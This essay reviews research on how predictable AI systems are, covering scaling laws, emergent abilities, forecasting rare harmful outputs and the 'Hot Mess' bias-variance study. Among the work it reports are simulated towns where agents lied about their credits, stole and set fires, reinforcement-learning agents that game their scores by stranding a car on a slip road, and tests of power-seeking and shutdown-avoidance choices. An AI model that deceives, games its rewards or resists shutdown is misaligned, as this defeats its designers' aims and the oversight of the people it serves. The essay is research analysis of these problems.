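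The way agents work together seems to matter at least as much as how many there are. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. By the paper's measure, agents working separately multiplied errors about 17 times relative to a single agent, and teams with a coordinator about 4 times. The larger figure presumably reflects mistakes that nobody checked before combining the results, since agents that never communicate can't mislead each other. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial questions that divide into separate parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

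In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test surprised their developers by acting together in an attack on Hugging Face. We can't tell from one incident whether ten agents would have been less surprising.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

The most publicised experiment with groups of agents started every group with the same number of agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, which ran for 15 days. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator. They kept diaries, read real news and had more than 120 tools, including ones for voting, punching, stealing and arson. The rules forbade the last three. Agents had to earn energy, and those that ran out died.

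The five towns differed only in their language models. Four used one model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the survivor counts come from the paper.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
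| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Some of these figures are disputed. The paper gives 237 violations for the mixed town, not 352, possibly because it leaves out failed attempts. Fortune (2026) also gives 183 for Grok, while Moneywise gives 204.

A bigger problem is that Akkil and colleagues ran each town only "several times" and report one representative run of each. They say that the numbers varied between runs but that each town's general character did not. They give no figure for the size of that variation, which is the most important result for predictability. If the general character really was the same every time, these towns were fairly predictable to anyone who had seen one run.

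Emergence AI draws a bolder conclusion from the mixed town, that a safe agent can "learn" bad behaviour from its neighbours. The evidence for this is thin, since the two Claude agents there committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. They committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok town's rate. Verdict quotes Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, as saying that agents that were predictable alone became less predictable when mixed with others. With one reported run per town, it is hard to tell whether mixing the agents had an effect or the results simply varied from run to run.

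The paper also says that violations varied with the model, not the agent's role. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three. All three had the same model and neighbours, so the difference came from either their roles or chance.

The number of crimes in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues wonder whether the agents had developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died. Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal, and Verdict reports that an agent voted to remove both itself and its partner after the two had turned to arson. If those two were Mira and Flora, as the company's name for the episode suggests, the town had lost the agents that committed nine tenths of its crimes.

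Which town looks orderly also depends on what one counts. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, which someone judging it by its crime figures would not have expected. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and said it had none left when the records showed that it did.

The company started a second experiment on 29 June 2026 and published it in September. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, but Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists seven towns with one model each and an eighth with a mixture, which probably explains the discrepancy. Each town again had ten agents, and the experiment lasted 16 days.

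This time, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the researchers interfered. They sent the agents fraudulent messages on day 4 and a false warning on day 10 that human lawmakers planned to shut them down. On day 13 they offered a tool for reading other agents' private diaries, openly labelled as the product of a hack. These interventions are useful tests of how agents respond to an attack, but they make it harder to say what the agents would have done on their own.

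The agents also developed their own expressions. La Nación reports that the researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, while the share in the Qwen and Mistral towns was almost always below 5%. Baronchelli notes that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. After twenty years of such experiments, it is not very surprising that a group forms conventions. But it is a practical problem when observers can no longer follow the conversation, because they can't write down sensible expectations about agents they don't understand. This happened with only ten agents, however, and the large differences between towns came from the model.

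The Grok town died out on day 4, much as it had in the first experiment with an earlier version of Grok. Two runs are a small sample, and the second included an attack on day 4, but anyone who used the first run to predict an early collapse in the second would have been right.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. It sells agents and the systems that keep them under control, and both Nitta and the company's post recommend a separate safety layer based on formal verification. That interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the company has released its prompts and logs for others to check. But it is a reason to trust the logs more than the post's broader claims, such as that agent societies either coordinate fully or collapse instantly. The Gemini town did neither, since all ten agents were still alive after 683 crimes.

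Akkil and colleagues plan to vary the population in later work. A fair test of Yasseri's claim would run the same town with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, perhaps thirty times each, and compare how widely the outcomes vary at each size. At 15 days a run, the test would need 1,800 days of running time, although the towns can run at the same time. The researchers would also have to decide whether 40 agents get four times as many credits and buildings as 10. If they don't, the results would reflect crowding as well as the number of agents.

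## Can surprises be forecast from smaller models and smaller tests?

Researchers can learn how 40 agents behave in a simulated town by running 40 agents in it. Testing a language model ten times larger than any that exists is much harder, as is testing a finished model on as many requests as its users will send in a year. In both cases developers have to test something smaller and extrapolate, which works far better for some questions than for others.

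### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of about 2.3.

A scaling law is a formula that relates this average loss to the resources that went into training. The most widely used one is

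loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers estimate the other values from small models. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. If the exponent *a* were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the middle term. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe such trends as remarkably consistent over several orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate the loss a given budget will achieve before spending it.

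Even forecasts of loss can go wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training text, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues write in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that the earlier advice led developers to train their models on too little text.

Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of forecasting from small models to hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. With four random settings per size they could see no scaling law, and they got an accurate one only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss, compared with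 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen random tries at the smaller size therefore give about the same chance of finding a good setting (73%) as four tries at the larger one. A poor forecast may just reflect badly tuned small models, although the researchers warn that small errors compound in extrapolation even when the models are well tuned.

### Abilities that arrive unannounced

Ganguli and colleagues contrast this smooth fall in average loss with particular abilities, which can appear abruptly. Their clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. They compare this difference in predictability to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day.

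A model's average loss can hide a big change in one ability because each ability contributes only a tiny part of the average. Suppose the digits in such sums make up one token in 100,000. If a model goes from guessing each digit, with a loss of 2.3, to being certain of the right one, with a loss of 0, its average loss falls by 0.000023, which is too small to see on a graph.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and add that people therefore can't predict it simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. Their definition compares models, whereas Bedau's depends on whether simulation is the only way to derive a result. Their claim about prediction applies only to extrapolating the score itself, so measuring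 something else in the small models might still give some warning.

Different models can gain the same ability at different sizes. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Wei and colleagues list above-chance results at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for DeepMind's Gopher and only 70 billion for Chinchilla. Chinchilla took about as much computing to train as Gopher, so a forecast based on parameter count alone would have been poor.

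Even the people who built a model may not know whether a failure will go away with size. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its makers suggested that its design might be the reason and recommended trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. The GPT-3 team had offered a possible explanation, not a firm forecast, and one case can't show how often experts misjudge the effects of scale.

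### Is it the ability or the measure?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has 30 symbols, and a model gets credit only if every symbol is right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is *p*³⁰.

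| Accuracy per symbol | Average number of wrong symbols | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong symbols falls steadily, but the last column barely changes and then jumps. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row has an 88% chance of scoring zero.

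Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. Even the smallest model did slightly better than chance when they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures, since widely used measures would account for many cases anyway. The results from LaMDA, a Google model family, are better evidence. The LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored the probability the models gave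 to the right option instead of whether they ranked that option first.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model either can do a sum or can't, the symbols in its answer will tend to be right or wrong together. At an accuracy of 0.80 per symbol, the chance of getting every symbol right could then be anywhere between 0.1% and 80%. Forecasting success on the whole task therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster as well as the accuracy per symbol.

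Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even at model sizes where the usual scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what size those scores would rise, so a smooth loss curve doesn't necessarily show when a model will become useful.

Some jumps remain even under smooth measures. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on the question sets MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability they gave to the right answer, and still saw sudden improvement. They add that in many practical settings people care about an all-or-nothing result. A program, for example, may not run at all if one symbol is wrong.

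Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also think the work of Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and the evidence supports this claim well. They don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Different results from the same recipe

Researchers usually train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed and few fell in between.

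The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trains only one model per size can't see that. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 48% chance of a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability. There is an 8% chance of a success followed by a failure, which looks as if the larger model has lost the ability.

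The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth measure of error, so the scoring can't fully explain them. They also found a real threshold in the number of layers. Single-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and the first successes appeared abruptly once a model had enough layers. Those successes came at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded, so "the size at which the ability appears" could mean either the size at which some runs first succeed or the size at which most do.

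Their evidence from language models is more limited. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its final part, and retrained it with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs split into two groups. The lower-scoring group got close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models didn't answer in the required format. The experiment is therefore mostly about learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning the subjects. A version with three times as many parameters reliably learned the format from the same mixture.

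Training a very large model hundreds of times would be far too expensive. If such a model is near a threshold, even a perfect forecast could only give a probability, and a single training run can't show whether that probability was right.

### Sudden shifts towards gaming

Larger agents can also suddenly start specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed scores in four simulated settings. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and recorded how well each agent did on the true aim.

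In one setting, an agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The true aim was to shorten the average journey, but the agent was scored on the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

This scores well because stopping one car can lower the average speed less than slowing all of them. Suppose 19 cars can travel at 25 metres a second if no other car joins, and letting in a twentieth slows them all to 22. The average speed is 22 if the twentieth car merges and 23.75 if it stays put. The passengers in the stopped car never arrive, but its speed of zero counts for only a twentieth of the average.

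For five of the nine flawed scores, agents did worse on the true aim as they became more capable, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends won't catch every such case. A designer who watches only the flawed score gets no warning either, because that score goes up.

Nine scores are a small sample, and the researchers chose the flaws. All four sudden shifts came from two of the settings, three from traffic and one from a simulated pandemic. In the Atari game Riverraid, larger agents generally did better by both the flawed score and the true one. Results in reinforcement learning can also vary greatly with the random seed, as Ganguli and colleagues note, so repeated runs would be needed before placing a threshold at a particular size. The study is good evidence that gaming can start abruptly, but it can't be used to estimate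 how often that happens.

Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new agent with a weaker one that people already trust and flagging large differences in behaviour. This could catch a shift before the agent goes into use, though it wouldn't forecast one.

### How good are forecasts of abilities?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

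The 39% figure slightly understates how many tasks scale regularly, because it counts only tasks that fit a simple curve and would exclude one whose scores followed a perfectly regular S-shape. But Lourie and colleagues also found that the same task could behave differently in different studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study and followed a clean trend in another, where details such as the number of answer choices were different. This is a more serious problem for forecasters, because a trend found in one laboratory may not appear in another.

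Newer methods do better on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past scores and losses of publicly available models and uses it to predict later scores. Its average error across 66 tasks is 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But a low average error is a poor guide to surprises, because it can hide a large error on a single task. The average would also be about 1.99 if the method missed 65 tasks by one point and the last by 66.

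Forecasting which of two options will do better is easier than forecasting a score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier project, DataDecide, that compared 25 collections of training text. Small models could predict how the collections would rank for a model with a billion parameters, using 0.01% of the computing. A ranking may be all a developer needs to choose training text, but it doesn't show whether a model will have a dangerous ability.

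The hardest case is an ability that no existing model has, because a row of scores at chance level gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues found a way round this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to improve at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in their instructions, and more fine-tuning data moves that point earlier still. Their method has three steps:

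1. Fine-tune several weak models on different amounts of data from the task.
2. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores start to rise above chance.
3. Fit a curve to those points and extend it back to the few examples that an ordinary user would supply.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" used versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to forecast when larger models would begin to succeed at four tasks, and came within 0.1 of the correct loss on all four. The method worked for models with up to 4.3 times as much training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 and 2.3 times on the other two tasks. Larger models had already succeeded at all four tasks, so the forecasts were tested against known results.

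At large scales, a margin of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues made one forecast for an ability that had not yet appeared. They predicted that models like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, and said they could not check this. The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion parameters, and the difference in loss between that size and 325 billion was only about 0.15.

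*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses hints instead of fine-tuning. Small models that fail a question may succeed when given part of the help they need. Researchers can therefore measure how scores depend on the hint and the model's scale, then estimate how a larger model would score without a hint. The main tests include only cases where some models in a series scored zero without hints and others didn't. That is sensible for checking a method, but it means the researchers already knew the ability would appear.

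In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated pattern. An internal part that tracks the previous token formed first, and its timing predicted the order in which the models gained the ability, with a correlation of 0.977. This typically gave warning about 15% of the training run in advance.

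Howe is a single author with no stated affiliation, so replication by others would be useful. The method also requires researchers to already know the ability's precursor, and he limits his claim to small models. The warning comes during a training run, after the developer has chosen the model's size. Even so, the result suggests that looking inside a model may reveal a coming change that its scores don't show.

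Further training after the main run makes all these forecasts harder. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), it can bring out hidden abilities and lead to very different scores for models with similar training compute. The paper therefore estimates an upper boundary, the score that the best models reach for a given amount of compute. This boundary may be more useful for safety because it allows for abilities that someone might later bring out in the model.

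These results support forecasting loss over a wide range of compute and many test scores over a short one. For an ability that hasn't appeared yet, the best-tested method can forecast results for models trained with up to about four times as much compute, and sometimes only twice as much. Snell and colleagues contrast this with the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on a task where smaller models had already begun to succeed.

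### One in a million

A finished model can surprise people without growing, because heavy use exposes behaviour too rare to show up in tests. If the probability per use is *p*, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For behaviour that occurs once in a million uses, the chance is about 0.1% in 1,000 tests and more than 99.99% in 10 million uses, which should produce about ten cases.

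Tests that find no cases of a behaviour set an upper limit on its likely rate, but the limit is not very useful. If *n* tests find no cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 cases in 10 million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million tests with no cases.

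Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. An ordinary test will almost always miss the behaviour whether this probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, but 1 in 10,000 is much more worrying.

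They estimate this probability for each of a few hundred requests and extrapolate from the ten largest values. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the negative logarithm of the probability for the riskiest requests by the same fraction. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

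Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of this table. The tenth-largest value marks the riskiest 1 in 100 requests, and the largest marks the riskiest 1 in 1,000.

| Riskiest request in every | Negative logarithm (base 10) | Elicitation probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
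| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The logarithm shrinks by a third at each step. None of the 1,000 requests would be likely to cause trouble in an ordinary test, but the worst of 100,000 is forecast to succeed about once in 60 attempts. The real method fits a line through all ten values rather than two, but the reasoning is the same.

Many small risks can also add up even if no single request is especially dangerous, just as at least one agent in a group of a hundred will often fail though each one rarely does.

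### What the tests found

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested several Claude models, using between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it from the model's probabilities without generating thousands of answers.

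The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests, was off by a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

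If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 on average, even if every successful forecast was off by a full factor of ten. The typical error is therefore much smaller than the average, but a developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts will miss.

The method did much better in a smaller experiment that was closer to real use. The researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, partly because the probabilities were larger. In 75% of cases, the method also correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

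They also tried the method on less hostile use. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance that any set of instructions would lead to the bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. The second figure is more relevant because developers need forecasts in those cases. Jones and colleagues note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in a real task.

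### When use differs from the test

The largest deployments simulated in these experiments were roughly a thousand times the size of the tests. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 requests to a service that handles a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but nobody can easily check this. The line is also fitted to only ten values, so one unusual request in the sample can change its slope.

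More seriously, the method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. Suppose one user in 10,000 phrases requests in a way the testers never thought of, and the model then misbehaves 1% of the time. The overall rate is one in a million, so 10 million uses would produce about ten cases. But if the test contains no requests of that kind, this misbehaviour won't show up in either the count of failures or the ten largest probabilities. Even a trial with 1,000 real users would have less than a 10% chance of including one such user.

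People don't always use a model for its stated purpose. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which in practice gave them access to the whole of GPT-3. Testing the game on adventure stories, a natural choice, would not have covered what these players did. Attackers are even harder to anticipate, because they change their requests when one approach fails.

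Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to estimate these probabilities while people use the model. The forecast would then draw on real requests, and a rising maximum could give warning before a failure occurs. This makes sense for gradual changes in use, but the warning might come too late for a sudden attack.

Somebody still has to decide what to monitor. The researchers could estimate the chance of a harmful answer because they had defined in advance what counted as harmful. Nobody had a reason to measure how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins until someone noticed the habit.

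## Are more capable agents harder to predict?

Researchers use small models to forecast whether an ability will appear. Some people expect highly capable agents to be unpredictable for a more basic reason, because they think predicting an agent's choices takes as much intelligence as making them. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem in a story about artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that extrapolation fails once people create intelligences greater than their own.

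### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they couldn't have worked out its exact moves in their heads. But they knew it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat nearly everyone.

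In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what a weak chess player means by believing that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster. The weak player is predicting that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The belief can't be about moves, because the weak player would guess the same next move for both men in a given position. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through a strange city may be unable to guess a single turn and still be sure where the car will end up.

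Arbital adds a thought experiment to show that the forecast of the result isn't just a summary of forecasts about moves. Suppose that at every turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, it has probably found something you missed, and you should think less of your own chances.

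A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that none of this is specific to intelligence. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection seems right, and it makes the argument more useful by extending it to simple agents. Any agent that keeps correcting its course towards a target can have predictable results and unpredictable actions. Its results are predictable only if it can reach the target in its surroundings, which the two overcorrecting heating programs could not do.

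The claim about moves is also limited to what people can foresee unaided, as Arbital's companion entry *Vinge's Principle* makes explicit. A programmer with a second copy of a deterministic chess program can predict every move by running it. The claim also fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where anyone who has mastered the game knows the best play, so no program can be too clever for them to follow.

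It also rules out only perfect prediction. Someone who guesses a champion's moves correctly 95% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting every move right in a 40-move game. If they played their guesses themselves, one wrong guess might be enough to lose. They would therefore be a much weaker player than the champion, even though they could predict most of the champion's moves.

### When the goal is unknown

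Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal. The passenger likewise has to know that the driver wants them to catch the flight. If the driver secretly wants to go somewhere else, greater driving skill makes the passenger's forecast worse.

Designers of learning agents have often been in that passenger's position. Pan and colleagues wanted shorter journeys, but their larger networks got a higher score by leaving a car on the slip road. People can predict a capable agent's results if they know what its training actually rewarded and have thought through what behaviour that reward allows.

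An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal may still be able to predict something about the agent. In an example from Arbital, someone finds a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Such guesses work because many different goals require similar means, but they are general, and someone worried about an agent would usually want more specific predictions.

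### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a stronger claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argued that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is a version of the chess argument. If a person could always predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can always predict its decisions.

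The proof has the same gap as the chess argument, because a person with a copy of the system could predict its decisions by running the copy. It is fair to say that the person and the copy together are as intelligent as the system, but then the theorem no longer rules out prediction by people with computers.

A second difficulty is that one wrong prediction is enough to satisfy the theorem. It would hold whether people could predict 99.99% of a system's actions or none of them, so a developer can learn very little from it about how much unpredictability to expect. Being smarter overall also doesn't make every action hard to predict. For example, a helpful superintelligent system will answer four when asked for the sum of two and two.

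Safety usually depends on a few outcomes, not on the exact sequence of actions. The owner of a delivery robot doesn't need to know its route to be sure that it can't leave a locked building. Yampolskiy's conclusion counts against any safety plan that requires a person to foresee every action before approving it. It doesn't rule out plans that limit what the system can do, provided the limits hold against a system more intelligent than the people who set them.

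### Splitting error into bias and variance

These arguments are about agents far better than people at some task. To find out how predictable present models are, researchers have to run the same model on the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether models fail consistently. The answer matters because a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal is a different danger from one that fails differently each time.

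They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a value of 1 means its attempts are right on average and all the error comes from variance.

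A high value doesn't mean that a model is erratic in the everyday sense. Suppose a smaller and a larger model get these results on the same task:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

The larger model's error is a quarter of the smaller model's, and its answers vary less between attempts, so its next answer would be easier to predict. Its error-incoherence is still more than twice as high, because bias fell faster than variance.

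The difference can be even larger with a single pass-or-fail test. A program that passes the test 10% of the time has a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09. One that passes 90% of the time has a squared bias of 0.01 and the same variance. The two programs are equally hard to predict, but error-incoherence is 10% for the first and 90% for the second. So error-incoherence describes what kind of failure to expect when a model fails, while variance is the better guide to how much its results vary from run to run.

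### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about how a model would behave in safety-related situations. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

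The clearest result is that, in every model and task, error-incoherence rose with the average length of the model's reasoning on a question or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

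That comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several wrong answers that need a long argument. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model was responding. In the same paper, when the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long attempts therefore seem to be a sign that a model is struggling, but giving a model a larger reasoning budget doesn't generally make its errors less consistent.

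The results for size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose as size increased, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for the same length of time, so reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

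Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface step by step. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance, as in the example above. In a survey, one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and it is hard to see how it could support a forecast about machines.

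Inconsistent errors are at least easier to reduce than consistent ones. The researchers averaged groups of o4-mini's answers and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the worked example, averaging six independent attempts would cut the larger model's variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and halve its total error. The smaller model's error would fall by only about a fifth, because its attempts tend towards the same wrong answer. Averaging can't help when an agent has already taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

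### A dispute over the word "incoherence"

In research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Within days, RobertM criticised that conclusion on the forum LessWrong in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026).

His main complaint was that the paper gave "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning but drew conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. Under the technical meaning, a model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent despite making hardly any errors, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also thought the abstract stressed the wrong results, since error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of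 the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

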